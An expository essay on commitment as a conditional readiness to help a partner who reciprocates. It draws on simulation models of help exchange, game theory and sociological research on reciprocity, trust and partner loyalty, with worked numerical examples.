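# Commitment as a disposition to reciprocal cooperation among agents

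## What commitment means here

Commitment, in one line of research on cooperation, is an agent's standing readiness to help a particular partner, provided that the partner helps in return. The smallest setting in which it can arise has two agents, A and B, who interact over a series of rounds. In any round, either agent may fall into need, by chance and independently of the other, and can then ask the other for help. Helping leaves the helper worse off, but by less than going without help would hurt the agent in need. Because they need help at different times, A cannot repay B immediately, and B can only hope for A's help later. A repeated situation of this kind is called a help exchange.

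In *The Viability of Cooperation Based on Interpersonal Commitment*, the sociologists Back and Flache (2006) simulated agents living in groups of 25. Each agent had a 0.2 probability of falling into distress in each round. An agent lost 1 point of fitness (the model's measure of how well an agent is doing) when it helped another, and 20 when it was in distress and got no help. Every agent started with 100 points and died if its score fell below zero. An agent could help only one other per round, and only if it was not in distress itself.

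A's commitment to B is a disposition, so it exists even in rounds when nobody needs anything, and one favour, however large, does not establish it. Michael, in *The Philosophy and Psychology of Commitment* (2022), counts this among the ordinary uses of the word: a committed birdwatcher has a lasting motivation to go birdwatching and to resist the alternatives. A's commitment is also specifically to B. An agent that helps whoever asks may be generous, but it has no commitment to B, since it would do the same for a stranger. A's willingness to help also depends on B helping in return, unlike the care of a parent who expects nothing back from an infant.

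That last part is difficult because, if it is taken literally, no agent can meet the condition before someone has done the first favour. Researchers who build simulations avoid this problem by letting agents help others who haven't yet helped them. In Back and Flache's model, an agent treats a stranger as though the stranger had already helped it once. The disagreement is about what happens after that first favour.

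### Does the condition govern every favour?

The condition that B reciprocate might apply throughout the relationship. A would then help B only while the favours between them stay in balance, which is called strict reciprocity or scorekeeping. Alternatively, the condition might apply only while the relationship is forming. In this case, called bonding, B's early help gets B accepted as a partner, and from then on A helps because B is in need, without tracking the balance. Smaniotto (2004), in *‘You scratch my back and I scratch yours’ versus ‘Love thy neighbour’*, illustrates the difference with a friend whose wallet has been stolen. The friend asks for a loan, a few days later for a lift to the police station, and three weeks after that for another loan, having repaid nothing. A scorekeeper would probably refuse the second loan, while someone who attends to the friend's need would probably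 help again.

De Vos, Smaniotto and Elsas (2001) compared exact versions of both readings in *Reciprocal Altruism Under Conditions of Partner Selection*, which Smaniotto reprinted in her dissertation. They named the two strategies Keeping Books Balanced and Commitment (the capital letter marks the strategy). An agent that follows Keeping Books Balanced refuses a partner who owes it a favour and otherwise helps if it can. An agent that follows Commitment helps a partner who has ever helped it, however many favours that partner has received since. It gives a newcomer one favour, but not a second until the newcomer has helped in return.

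Suppose A needs help and B gives it. B then needs help twice, and A helps both times. B has now received two favours and given one. When B needs help a third time, A refuses under Keeping Books Balanced and helps under Commitment.

B has been unlucky in this history but has not cheated, since it has never turned A down. Such bad luck is not unusual. If each new need is equally likely to strike either agent, there is one chance in eight that the three needs following A's all fall on B. A pair of scorekeepers will run into this trouble repeatedly. When they are even, they grant the next request, whoever makes it, and the one who was helped then owes a favour. Half the time the next need falls on the debtor, who gets nothing, and the debt remains until the creditor needs help. If only one of them is in need at a time and neither leaves, the pair refuses one request in three over the long run,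 although both are willing and able to cooperate throughout.

Bonding avoids these refusals, but it lets B help A once and then live off A's readiness to help indefinitely. Groups of more than two have some protection against this, because under the rule of de Vos and colleagues an agent asked for help by several former helpers chooses the one who has helped it most often, and considers debts only to break a tie. The risk of exploitation is why many theorists have preferred the scorekeeping reading. When the biologist Robert Trivers introduced reciprocal altruism in 1971 (helping a non-relative at a loss to oneself, which is beneficial overall because the other later returns the help), he required that altruists cut off those who do not reciprocate. Smaniotto replies that cutting partners off also does harm where need is unpredictable. A partner refused during a bad spell may find someone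 less exacting or may not survive, and either way the scorekeeper has lost a source of future help. The dispute is therefore over whether agents lose more to exploiters or by dropping good partners too early, which depends on how irregular need is and how common exploiters are.

It is hard to tell from the outside which rule a pair of agents follows, because matching totals of favours given and received are consistent with both. If A and B help each other whenever either is in need, and both are equally prone to need, the totals will match in the long run. Smaniotto makes this point against much of the anthropological evidence on food sharing, which rests on correlations between food given and food received. The order of events distinguishes the two rules, particularly what A does when B is behind and asks again.

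There are also positions in between. Stevens and Duque (2016) contrast calculated reciprocity, in which help depends on the partner's last action, with "emotional bookkeeping", in which a partner's help produces a good overall attitude towards that partner, which in turn produces help. Such an agent responds to how it has fared but keeps no exact tally. Hruschka and Henrich (2006) describe successful strategies that keep accounts over the medium term, forgive a good deal, and tend to defect against strangers once they have enough partners. Back and Flache treat commitment as a matter of degree, the extent to which an agent's cooperation with a partner becomes unconditional after some initial cooperative acts by that partner. In a later article, *The Adaptive Rationality of Interpersonal Commitment* (2008), they apply the term "interpersonal commitment" to people who become unconditionally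 cooperative in long relationships. Their usage builds the bonding reading into the word, while the definition at the head of this section leaves the question open.

### Other senses of the word

For the economist Thomas Schelling, a commitment is a move by which an agent gives up some of its own options to change what others do. For example, a driver in a game of chicken might pull off the steering wheel and hold it out of the window. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) stress in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* that such a move can benefit the agent even in a single encounter. Reciprocal help, by contrast, takes at least two occasions.

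Philosophers also use "commitment" to mean sticking to one's own intention, which need not involve a partner. Someone who has decided on the cinema stops weighing it against the theatre. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou describes this as treating the other option as "off the table".

Lastly, a commitment can be an obligation that one agent owes another, typically because of a promise. Computer scientists have formalized this as "social commitment". A can be ready to help B without having promised to, and that readiness alone doesn't give B a right to the help.

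### The game theory behind the models

Nearly all the work on help exchange defines itself against the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of the temptation not to cooperate. Two players choose simultaneously between cooperating and defecting. If both cooperate, each receives R (the reward), and if both defect, each receives P (the punishment). If only one defects, the defector receives T (the temptation) and the cooperator S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when

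T > R > P > S.

Suppose a player who cooperates gives up 1 point so that the other player gains 20. A player then gets T = 20 by defecting against a cooperator, R = 19 if both cooperate, P = 0 if both defect, and S = −1 by cooperating with a defector. Whatever the other does, a player gets 1 point more by defecting, but if both defect for this reason, each gets 0 instead of 19.

Repeated play changes the calculation, because a player can now answer today's defection tomorrow. (For the repeated game theorists usually add the condition 2R > T + S, so that steady mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.) The political scientist Robert Axelrod called the influence of later encounters on present choices the shadow of the future. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the probability that there will be another round, or equivalently the weight of the next round's payoff relative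 to this one's. Against a partner who cooperates until the first defection and never again, permanent cooperation earns R/(1 − δ), and defection earns T once and P ever after. Cooperation does at least as well when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P),

which with the payoffs above is only 1/20. Where help is cheap to give and valuable to get, even a short shadow suffices.

The most famous strategy for the repeated game is Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. It won both computer tournaments that Axelrod organised in the 1980s, and many readers took it as the model of how reciprocity works. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving program code from the second tournament and reran it. Tit for Tat won again, but they also found that the original field of entrants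 was especially favourable to it. Its victory is therefore weaker evidence that it works well in general than its reputation suggests.

Tit for Tat is also a poor guide to help exchange, as de Vos and colleagues explain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players move in every round and each sees what the other did. In a help exchange, each encounter is only half of such a game. One agent asks, the other grants or refuses, and the roles are reversed later, if at all. If B has not returned A's favour, A may not have needed anything since, or may have asked someone else. Even if B did refuse, B may have been in distress or have already given that round's help to another agent. A cannot tell whether B was unwilling or unable to help, so there may be no "previous move" to copy.

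One can still ask when cooperation pays for a self-interested agent in this setting, and Back and Flache worked out an answer for two agents. They assumed the harshest possible conditional rule, Grim Trigger, under which an agent never helps again after the first failure to help on either side, even a failure due to distress. Two such agents cooperate until the round in which both are in distress together. Write p for the probability of distress per round. By their formulas, an agent in such a pair can expect to give help (1 − p)/p times before the end. One that always refuses saves those costs, but it forgoes help that it would otherwise have received (1 − p)²/p times. If giving help costs c and going without it costs d, cooperation is the better course when

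c < d(1 − p).

With their values (c = 1, d = 20, p = 0.2), a cooperator gives help four times on average, losing 4 in total, and a defector misses help 3.2 times, losing 64. The inequality shows when cooperation can be rational, but it can't be used to choose between strict reciprocity and bonding, because Grim Trigger is far less forgiving than either.

Real partners can also leave, which the ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma rules out. An agent with this option can walk away from a defector (an agent that accepts help and gives none) instead of retaliating. Several simulation studies that Back and Flache review arrived at the rule of cooperating but abandoning anyone who defects. When enough agents follow it, cooperators stay together in stable pairs and defectors are left with each other. This works even in large anonymous populations, where an exploiter could otherwise cheat one partner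 and disappear into the crowd. Exit alone leaves the next partner to chance, so De Vos and colleagues added partner selection, which lets an agent decide whom to ask and whose request to grant. The two readings again lead to different choices. Suppose A has exchanged favours successfully with B and has also done C a favour that C has not returned. When A next needs help, A turns to C under Keeping Books Balanced, because C owes a favour, and to B under Commitment, because B has proved helpful.

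To find out which strategies last, modellers let them compete over time, usually under some form of replicator dynamics, in which a strategy spreads in proportion to its success. If a strategy has a share x of the population and an average fitness f, and the average fitness of the whole population is F, then its share in the next generation is xf/F. Strategies that do better than average grow, and those that do worse shrink. Back and Flache apply this principle each time an agent dies and is replaced. The probability that the new agent follows a given strategy equals that strategy's share of the group's total fitness. If a group has 20 cooperators with 80 points each and 5 defectors with 100 each, the cooperators hold 1,600 of the 2,100 points, so the new agent is a cooperator with a probability of about 0.76. This is lower than the cooperators' 0.80 share of the population, so their share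 will tend to fall.

Replicator dynamics of this kind selects only among the strategies present at the start. The game theorist Ken Binmore objected for this reason to drawing large conclusions from computer tournaments, whose outcomes depend heavily on which strategies are entered. His objection applies to the comparison of Keeping Books Balanced with Commitment, because de Vos and colleagues gave them only one other competitor, an agent that always asks for help and never gives it.

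## Sociological roots: why people stay with a partner, 1951 to 2000

Two people who meet for the first time, unlike simulated agents, have no strategy written for them in advance. Each one's best act depends on what the other does, a problem that the sociologist Talcott Parsons and several collaborators described in 1951 as double contingency. They called the two parties ego and alter. Ego's rewards depend on alter's reaction, which depends on what ego chose. Schulz-Schaeffer (2005) concludes in *From Conditional Commitments to Generalized Media* that neither can choose well without predicting the other, so the pair may end in deadlock.

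The Prisoner's Dilemma played once has no deadlock of this kind, since defection is the better choice whatever the other player does. The difficulty appears when the game is repeated. Suppose that help costs the giver c and is worth b to the receiver, that both players move in every round, and that another round follows with probability δ. A can either cooperate until B first defects or defect from the start, and B has the same two options. Against a defector, A does best to defect. Against a conditional cooperator, A does best to cooperate, as long as the future matters enough. If A thinks that B is a conditional cooperator with probability q, then cooperating is the better bet when

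q > c(1 − δ) / [δ(b − c)].

With c = 1, b = 20 and δ = 0.9, A should cooperate if q, the chance that B will too, is greater than 1/171. If instead c = 10 and b = 12, q must exceed 5/9. Deadlock is therefore a serious danger mainly where the burden of helping is large relative to the benefit, or where the two may not meet again.

Parsons's own solution was that people share norms, which tell each of them what to expect from the other. Schulz-Schaeffer proposes a solution that doesn't rely on shared norms: the conditional self-commitment, in which A tells B, "I will do P if you do Q". This gives B a reason to do Q and also makes A more predictable. But A must have something that B wants and must know that B wants it, and B must believe the announcement. If B is suspicious, B is no better off than before, because A can easily promise help without meaning it.

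### The norm of reciprocity

Alvin Gouldner (1960), in *La norma de reciprocidad* (*The Norm of Reciprocity*), described the same deadlock. Two parties each have something the other wants, but each suspects the other would like to take without giving. Each therefore tells the other to go first, like delegates to a disarmament conference. Gouldner's answer was a moral rule that makes two minimal demands, that people help those who have helped them and that they not injure those who have helped them. He called the rule a "starting mechanism" because, if both parties hold to it, whoever goes first has some grounds for expecting a return. He suspected that the rule was as universal as the incest taboo.

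Gouldner distinguished three things that the word "reciprocity" had covered. All three appear in the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski's account of fishermen and inland villagers who exchanged fish for vegetables. The first is the exchange itself, in which each side's giving depends on the other's. The second is the villagers' belief that people who help will generally receive help. The third is the moral norm that one ought to repay. Self-interest may be enough to keep the exchange going while the two sides need each other equally. The norm matters most when one side is powerful enough to take without giving, because it gives that side a motive to repay when self-interest no longer does.

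Like commitment, this obligation is conditional. It arises from what the other person has done, whereas a husband's duties to his wife, in Gouldner's example of a social role, come with the role. Gouldner left open whether the norm requires a return of roughly equal value or only some return. He thought that only evidence could settle this, and noted that even people who wanted to comply would find a demand for exact equality unbearable. The size of a debt is also hard to determine, since in his account it depends on how badly the receiver needed help, how much the giver could spare, what the giver's motives were and whether the giver acted freely. A loan from someone who can barely afford it creates a larger debt than the same sum from a rich friend.

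Gouldner also argued that outstanding debts hold people together. In the Kula, a system of ceremonial gifts that Malinowski studied, a return gift might take as long as a year. Until then the receiver is obliged to keep the peace with the giver, and the giver has a practical reason not to break with someone who still owes a gift. Gouldner therefore expected societies to have customs that keep people in debt. He found one in Vartan Bhanji, a system of gift exchange in the Punjab. When guests leave a wedding, the hostess gives them sweets. She calls some of the sweets theirs, in return for what they once gave her, and adds a few more that she calls her own. The extra sweets leave the guests in her debt, and on the next occasion they return these and add some more.

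A scorekeeper would refuse a guest who already owed sweets, and the exchange would stop. Gouldner instead treats the debt as a reason to continue. The obligation ends once the receiver has repaid it, so this isn't quite bonding. The Commitment strategy of de Vos and colleagues keeps helping a partner whatever the balance, once early exchanges with that partner have gone well. The difference may be small in practice, because if partners require only roughly equal returns, they soon lose track of who owes whom, and neither can be sure that the debt has been repaid.

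People may also keep track of favours without acting on that knowledge. Gouldner cites the sociologist William Foote Whyte, who observed two friends, Alec and Frank. While they were friends, Whyte never heard either of them discuss the favours he did for the other. After they quarrelled, each complained that the other was not behaving as he should, given past favours. A researcher who had watched them only during the friendship might have concluded that neither was keeping track.

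The norm explains why the first favour is less risky and why the receiver feels bound to return it. It explains much less about why A would prefer B to C. If both have helped A, A owes something to both, and can repay them without forming a lasting attachment to either. Gouldner did see one troubling effect on the choice of partners, since people who expect repayment may deal mainly with those who can repay and neglect those who cannot. He mentions children, old people and people with disabilities, and infers that moral codes must contain other basic principles besides reciprocity. A partner in a help exchange who has had a run of bad luck is temporarily in much the same position.

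### Side bets

Howard Becker explained steadiness differently in *Notes on the Concept of Commitment*, published the same year. He used "commitment" for whatever keeps a person to a consistent line of action, whether or not another person is involved. It arises through a side bet, which makes interests originally unrelated to the action depend on continuing it. For example, someone who would like to change jobs may stay because they would otherwise lose a pension and a flat owned by the employer.

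The idea also applies to a pair who help each other. Suppose B's sister looks after A's children, both families attend the same church, and A rents a workshop from B's uncle. A could then lose much more than B's goodwill by refusing to help B. If A loses c by helping and expects a refusal to put other interests worth s at risk, A has a reason to help whenever s is greater than c. This holds even in a single encounter, where an agent with no such stakes would defect.

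That comparison doesn't include B's own conduct. A would have the same reason to help even if B had never returned a favour and never would, as long as the childcare and the workshop depended on A's help. Side bets can therefore explain why someone keeps helping a partner, but they leave out the condition that makes the help reciprocal. They may still be useful to a pair of scorekeepers, because a relationship that A can't easily leave has a better chance of surviving a bad spell in which B has asked for help three times running.

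Becker pointed out that side bets often result from taking part in social organisations, so people may acquire them without meaning to bind themselves. Schelling's driver, by contrast, throws away a steering wheel on purpose. Fontaine, in *Behavioral Consistency in Economics and Sociology*, describes this as a contrast between disciplines. Economists of the period treated commitment as a decision to bind oneself to a course of action, while sociologists saw it more as the result of social forces acting on a person's decisions.

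Most tests of Becker's idea have concerned employees and their jobs. *Becker's Side-Bet Theory of Commitment Revisited* (1997) discusses a 1990 meta-analysis in which Cohen and Lowenberg pooled 50 studies and found little support for the theory. They also thought that the earlier research had severe limitations, including its measures of commitment. Later work with a revised measure was more favourable to Becker. Even a clear result would be only indirect evidence about pairs of people, because an employee's pension can depend on staying at a firm even if nobody there has ever done the employee a favour.

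### Returning to the same partner

Laboratory research on social exchange defined commitment as behaviour that experimenters could count. People are committed if they keep dealing with the same partner when others are available, some of them offering better terms. This behavioural commitment does not amount to a readiness to help. People might return to a partner because they have become attached, because they fear that someone else would cheat them, or because looking for someone else takes effort. An experiment provides evidence of attachment only to the extent that its design removes the other two motives.

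Karen Cook and Richard Emerson studied commitment in exchange networks as early as 1978. In such a network, each person can trade with only some of the others, and some people have more choice of partner than others. Cheshire and Cook (2004), in *The Emergence of Trust Networks under Uncertainty*, describe that study as the first in a line of research that has consistently found that people begin to settle on particular partners when they believe they are at risk, usually of exploitation. The partners may know nothing about each other except how their past exchanges went. Fear was part of the explanation from the start, but it was hard to separate from attachment, because a partner who has dealt honestly in risky conditions is both safer than a stranger and easier to like.

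Kollock (1994), in *The Emergence of Exchange Structures*, varied the risk directly. Some participants knew the true value of the goods they were trading while they negotiated. Others learned it only afterward, so a trader could misrepresent the goods and get away with it for that round. Cheshire and Cook compare the two conditions to the markets for rice and rubber, since buyers can judge the quality of rice much more easily. Participants formed commitments more often when they did not know the value in advance. They went back to traders who had been honest about their goods and passed up potentially more profitable exchanges with untested traders.

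The effort of finding a new partner can't readily explain this difference, because it gave participants a reason to stay under both conditions. The conditions differed in whether quality was hidden, so the natural interpretation is that people stayed to protect themselves against being cheated. Attachment may also have been a motive. Honesty means more when a trader could have lied, so participants may have grown fonder of honest partners in the riskier market, but counting repeat trades can't establish whether they did.

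Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues studied who stays with a partner as well as when they stay. They distinguished general trust, a person's expectations about people at large, from trust in a particular partner. *Trust and commitment formation* (Yamagishi, Yamagishi and colleagues, 1995) found that social uncertainty made buyers and sellers in a simulated market more likely to commit to each other. *Trust and commitment under social uncertainty* (Yamagishi, Watabe and colleagues, 1996) found the same effect, and also that people with low general trust formed mutual commitments more often than people with high general trust. A third prediction failed in the 1996 experiment.

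The best-known test is a pair of experiments in Yamagishi, Cook and Watabe's *Uncertainty, trust, and commitment formation in the United States and Japan* (1998). Participants could stay with a given partner or leave for a pool of unknown ones. The average return was higher outside the relationship in every version of the design, but people still gave up sizeable sums to stay. They were more likely to stay when they were uncertain about the probability of a loss, and also when they were uncertain about its size. As predicted, high trusters formed committed relations less often than low trusters when they faced social uncertainty.

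It is possible to see why with a simple calculation. Suppose that an honest new partner would be worth g more to A than the present one, that a dishonest one would leave A worse off by L, and that A believes a share h of the people in the pool to be honest. On average, leaving pays if

h > L / (g + L).

If L is 10 and g is 2, A should leave only if more than five strangers in six are honest. If g is 10, the threshold falls to half. General trust amounts to a high estimate of h, so people with high general trust will leave for a smaller gain than people with low trust. Someone who dislikes risk will demand a larger gain still, and may stay even when the average return outside is higher, in effect giving up some return for safety.

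These results rule out the idea that people stayed simply because they had no better alternative on average. They also suggest that attachment matters less than one might have thought, since the people with the lowest opinion of strangers stayed most, which would be surprising if staying mainly expressed warmth towards others. But low trusters may also become attached once they find somebody they can rely on. Cheshire and Cook report that people who form behavioural commitments have higher trust, so someone can have a low opinion of people in general and a high opinion of one partner.

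Yamagishi's *Cross-societal experimentation on trust* notes the common belief that Japanese business relations are marked by high trust, while observers such as Tocqueville and Fukuyama have credited Americans with high general trust. *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* (Yamagishi and Yamagishi, 1994) had distinguished trust, a bias towards a favourable view of a partner about whom one has incomplete information, from assurance, the perception that the partner's incentives will lead it to cooperate. Two firms that have traded for decades may cooperate because each knows what the other would lose by cheating, whatever either thinks of strangers, and an outsider could easily mistake this for unusually high trust in people generally.

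### Evidence of attachment

Edward Lawler and Jeongkoo Yoon explained commitment mainly through emotion. In work published in 1993, they described partners who stayed together and gave each other gifts without explicitly demanding anything in return. *Commitment in exchange relations* (1996) reports three laboratory experiments that tested their later theory of how this happens. The theory begins with power, which one party has over another to the extent that the other depends on it. If A would lose 10 points without B, and B would lose 10 without A, their power is equal and totals 20. If the losses were 15 and 5, the total would be the same, but the party with less to lose would have more power.

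Lawler and Yoon predicted that pairs with more equal power and more total power would exchange more. Successful exchanges make both parties feel good, and as these feelings accumulate, the two begin to see their relationship as a unit with some value of its own. They should then stay together despite attractive alternatives, give each other token gifts, and contribute to a new joint venture. Back and Flache cite the 1993 and 1996 work as experimental evidence that people continue to deal with the same partner when more valuable or cheaper alternatives are available.

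The gifts are the most interesting evidence for inferring a disposition. Someone who stays only to avoid the effort of searching has no reason to give gifts. Fear of being cheated elsewhere doesn't directly explain them either, though a frightened person might use small gifts to keep a reliable partner. Contributing to a joint venture shows more confidence, since the contributor depends on the partner to do the same, but a calculating person would also contribute if the partner had proved dependable. The experiments can therefore show that fear and the effort of searching aren't a full explanation, but they don't rule out self-interest.

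Gulati and Sytch (2007) allow for two explanations of close cooperation between organisations that depend heavily on one another. Their relationships may become less instrumental as feelings develop between the parties. The parties also have more at stake, which is itself a good reason to keep things running smoothly. Because both mechanisms predict closer cooperation, an observer cannot tell from the closeness alone which is operating.

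Molm, Takahashi and Peterson (2000) studied something closer to a help exchange in *Risk and trust in social exchange*. They compared negotiated exchange, in which two people settle the terms beforehand, with reciprocal exchange, in which each gives without negotiation or a binding agreement and can only hope for a return. Reciprocal exchange produced stronger trust and stronger affective commitment, meaning a felt attachment to the partner. Classical exchange theorists had expected this. Giving voluntarily reveals more about a partner than delivering under a binding agreement, which may only be compliance.

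This experiment compared how people felt about their partners, which is more direct evidence of attachment than a count of repeat exchanges, since fear could make a person stay with a partner without liking them any better. The result also fits Gouldner's account of debt, because in reciprocal exchange there is always an interval when one side has given and the other has not. The result doesn't show that attachment caused people to help. The feeling may come after the decision to help, and a person who has been treated well may feel attached and still keep a careful tally.

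Experiments can also take away the choice of partner, so that nobody can be staying out of fear of strangers or to save the effort of looking. Cheshire and Cook describe experiments, again in the United States and Japan, in which participants decided how many coins to entrust to a partner, and the partner decided whether to return them. Some participants kept the same partner throughout, and others were paired at random each time. Those with fixed partners entrusted more and cooperated more. This gain must come from the relationship itself, which includes the prospect of retaliation in the next round as well as any attachment. Participants with random partners cooperated at similar rates in the two countries, which does not fit well with the simple view that Americans are readier to cooperate with strangers.

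Even where attachment is the best explanation, most of these experiments provide little evidence about whether reciprocity governs every favour. Both sides gain from the same transaction in a trade, so a buyer who returns to an honest seller every week never has to decide whether to help a seller who already owes three favours and needs a fourth. Kollock's participants may have been loyal to honest traders but prepared to leave at the first lie, in which case reciprocity was a condition of every exchange. Or they may have been willing to forgive one lie from a trader who had been honest ten times. Both would look like commitment as long as the partner behaved well.

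A sharper test would give participants a partner who had helped them several times and then, through bad luck, could not help for a while. It would also let them switch, without spending time or effort, to a new partner whose honesty the experimenter guaranteed. Participants who stayed and helped the first partner could not be doing so from fear of being cheated or to avoid a search. If they kept helping as the partner's debt grew, strict reciprocity would also be hard to defend as an explanation.

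### When loyalty is a mistake

Staying can also be bad for the person who stays. Yamagishi and Yamagishi argue that commitment is a standard solution to social uncertainty, but becomes a liability as opportunities outside the relationship improve. In the calculation above, with a possible loss of 10, an honest stranger who offers 40 more than the present partner is worth trying if more than one in five strangers is honest. A low truster who puts the figure at one in ten will stay, and so will never find out that the estimate was wrong. They argue that general trust helps people leave relationships they have outgrown.

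Side bets can keep people where they are even when they have no mistaken beliefs. *Life's chances and choices* (2001) examines two solicitors, one successful and one not, to see how people become locked into careers over time. It finds some support for Becker, but also finds that people rationalise events afterwards, which plays an important part in keeping them where they are. Two cases cannot show how common the process is, but they give a reason for caution about the reports of attachment on which the exchange experiments partly rely, because someone who would lose too much by leaving may come to describe staying as what they wanted.

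Back and Flache cite research by the psychologist Caryl Rusbult and colleagues on battered women who stay with their husbands, and list this as an extreme case of commitment. A woman's staying is weak evidence that the couple help each other. She may be attached to her husband, but she may also have nowhere to go, or children and a home that depend on him. Gouldner's remarks on power apply to such cases. If one party has few alternatives and the other has many, the stronger party can keep receiving while giving little or nothing back, and the relationship may last for years.

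If commitment is a readiness to help provided that the partner helps in return, much of this staying would not count as commitment, because the partner does not help in return. It could still count under the bonding reading if the partner was kind at first and became exploitative only later.

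## How a partner's commitment differs from food or shelter

An agent can get through a bad round either because it has food of its own or because another agent is willing to share. The anthropologist Boissevain (1969), in *Patrons as Brokers*, called these two kinds of resource first-order and second-order. First-order resources, such as land, jobs and wealth, are those a person controls directly. Second-order resources are relationships with people who control first-order ones. Boissevain was studying patronage, in which one person uses resources to assist or protect another who lacks them. A landowner who gives a labourer work is a patron, and someone who owns no land but can persuade a landowner to hire the labourer is a broker. He observed that the same person usually plays both roles.

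B's commitment to A is a special kind of second-order resource for A because it involves a readiness to help in return for help. Other second-order resources may not, as when a landowner listens to a broker because of family ties or fear. Boissevain was describing people, but it seems reasonable to extend his distinction to software agents, since a program that has run out of computing time and can get some from another program is in much the same position as a landless person who knows a landowner. Research on artificial agents uses a similar idea, "relational capital". Castelfranchi (2011), in *Trust and relational capital*, treats the trust that others place in an agent as that agent's capital, and as a form of power, because it helps the agent get selected as a partner. This capital results from the other agents' beliefs and goals.

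B's commitment is a trait of B, the helper, but an asset to A, who receives the help. If A and B are committed to each other, there are two dispositions and two assets, and either commitment can end without the other. A may still be ready to help B after B has lost interest in A. A is then burdened by its own disposition and has no asset, even if A believes B is still committed.

### What one committed partner is worth

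The values from Back and Flache's simulation can be used to quantify this asset for a pair of agents. In each round, each agent has an independent 0.2 probability of needing help. An agent loses 20 points if its need is unmet and 1 point if it helps the other.

| Who is in need | Probability | A's loss alone | A's loss with B as a committed partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 0.16 | 20 | 0 |
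| Only B | 0.16 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0.04 | 20 | 20 |

Alone, A expects to lose 0.2 × 20 = 4 points per round. With one committed partner, B, A expects to lose 0.04 × 20 + 0.16 × 1 = 0.96 points per round, which is 3.04 fewer. B's commitment reduces A's expected loss by 3.2 points, while A's own commitment to B increases it by 0.16.

Independence matters a great deal here. Let p be the probability that an agent is in need, r the probability that both are in need in the same round, d the cost of unmet need and c the cost of helping. The saving per round is then

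(p − r)(d − c).

If both partners always fall into need together, r equals p and the relationship saves nothing. If they never do, r is 0 and the saving rises to 3.8. A farmer who fears drought should therefore want a friend in another valley, because a neighbour's harvest will fail in the same year. Stored food does not have this weakness, as long as it keeps. Smaniotto notes that our hunter-gatherer ancestors had no practical way to store meat, and that a large animal usually provided more than one person could eat. A hunter lost little by sharing the surplus and reduced the risk of starving later.

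A partner's commitment also removes a smaller share of the loss when need is frequent. When p is 0.8, the relationship again saves 3.04 points, but A would lose 16 alone, so B's commitment removes less than a fifth of the loss, compared with about three-quarters when p is 0.2. Adding a third agent doesn't necessarily help. If three agents are all ready to help one another, and each can help only once per round, the average loss is still 0.96, because the third agent needs help as well as giving it.

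All of this assumes that B helps whenever it can, as a bonding agent would. Two scorekeepers refuse a third of the requests they could grant, so their relationship saves only about 2.03 points per round. Bonding is therefore worth about 1 point more per round than strict reciprocity with a partner who keeps helping, but A loses 0.16 points per round by bonding with one who has stopped. On these figures alone, bonding does better on average as long as more than about 14% of partners keep helping. If each act of help took 10 points from the helper instead of 1, the threshold would be 75%. The true thresholds are probably higher, because this calculation ignores the chance that A would find a better partner after leaving an exploiter.

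### Comparing the two kinds of resource

Eating food uses it up, and shelter wears out more slowly. Whether a favour uses up B's commitment depends on the rule B follows. If B is a scorekeeper, each favour reduces what A can still ask for, so A should save its requests for serious trouble, as it would save food. Under bonding, B is as ready to help after a favour as before. B may even be readier, since in one version of Back and Flache's commitment strategy an agent becomes more inclined to help a partner each time it helps. The favour still uses up B's time, food or other resources, so B can be willing but unable to help twice in quick succession.

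A can eat its own food whenever it chooses, but it gets B's help only if B decides to give it. A can influence that decision by being a good partner. The difference is one of degree, because A's ownership of land also depends on other people respecting it, and money is useful only while others accept it. But A can spend money with any shopkeeper, while only B can provide B's commitment.

This also makes commitment hard to sell or seize. A can sell its grain to C, and a thief can steal it, but if A "sold" B's commitment, B would still have no reason to help C. A can, however, ask B to help C as a favour to A. Brokers make their living this way. According to Boissevain, they provide their services without specifying what the client owes or when, and the resulting debts expand their credit. A rival can't take B's commitment by force, but may win B over by being a better partner. Software agents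 may be more exposed to theft. If B recognises A only by a password, anyone who steals the password can collect the help B intended for A.

Brokers eventually try to convert their relationships into first-order resources. Boissevain studied one Sicilian broker's attempt and concluded that such conversions are hazardous and may lead to a downward spiral of credit and finally bankruptcy. A could run into similar trouble in a help exchange with B, who may be happy to feed A when A is hungry but much less happy to fill A's storeroom.

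A can see how much food it has, but it cannot directly observe how willing B is to help. Tooby and Cosmides (1996) point out in *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox* that in good times a close friend and a fair-weather friend may behave very similarly. The best evidence is what a friend does when A is in serious trouble, particularly how much the friend will sacrifice for a given benefit to A. But A has every reason to avoid such trouble. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that people in safe modern societies may therefore have many warm acquaintances and remain unsure whether any of them would help in a crisis.

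An agent can gather food alone, but building a commitment requires a partner. Early help or a believable conditional self-commitment can start one. Tooby and Cosmides describe how the tie might then grow stronger. If A is unusually valuable to B, B has a stake in A's survival. This makes B valuable to A, so A gains a stake in B's survival, which makes A even more valuable to B. They give no formula, but a simple one can illustrate the process. Suppose that B starts with a stake of 1 in A, that A starts with none in B, and that each one's total stake is its starting stake plus 0.8 times the other's total. The stakes settle at about 2.8 for B and 2.2 for A, so the initially one-sided interest becomes nearly equal. If the multiplier were 1 or more, the stakes would grow without limit, which is impossible for creatures with finite time and energy. The process also depends on each side being able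 to tell how much the other values it, so a good deceiver could exploit it.

A can lose food and shelter to fire, rot or theft. A loses B's commitment if B dies or leaves for good, and the commitment becomes useless if a permanent disability prevents B from helping. A can also destroy it by treating B badly, or by treating the relationship too much like a loan. Back and Flache quote Randolph Nesse, who reports a finding by Mills and Clark that prompt repayment between friends weakens the relationship. Nesse also cites research in which people complied more with requests from friends than from strangers, while a favour done beforehand increased compliance more among strangers. This is roughly what we would expect if reciprocity matters more when a relationship is forming than in each later favour. These findings are weaker evidence about a friend who never returns anything, since people may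 dislike prompt repayment and still expect help eventually.

### Does it matter who gives the help?

Some resources are worth more from one person than from another. In *Resource Theory of Social Exchange*, the psychologists Foa and Foa called this particularism and made it one of the dimensions on which they classified resources. Of their six classes, love, status and services depend for their value largely on who provides them or on the relationship between provider and recipient, much more than information, goods and money do. *Understanding Status as a Social Resource* (2014) contrasts money, which has the same objective value whatever its source, with status, whose value can depend on whether it comes from people one respects.

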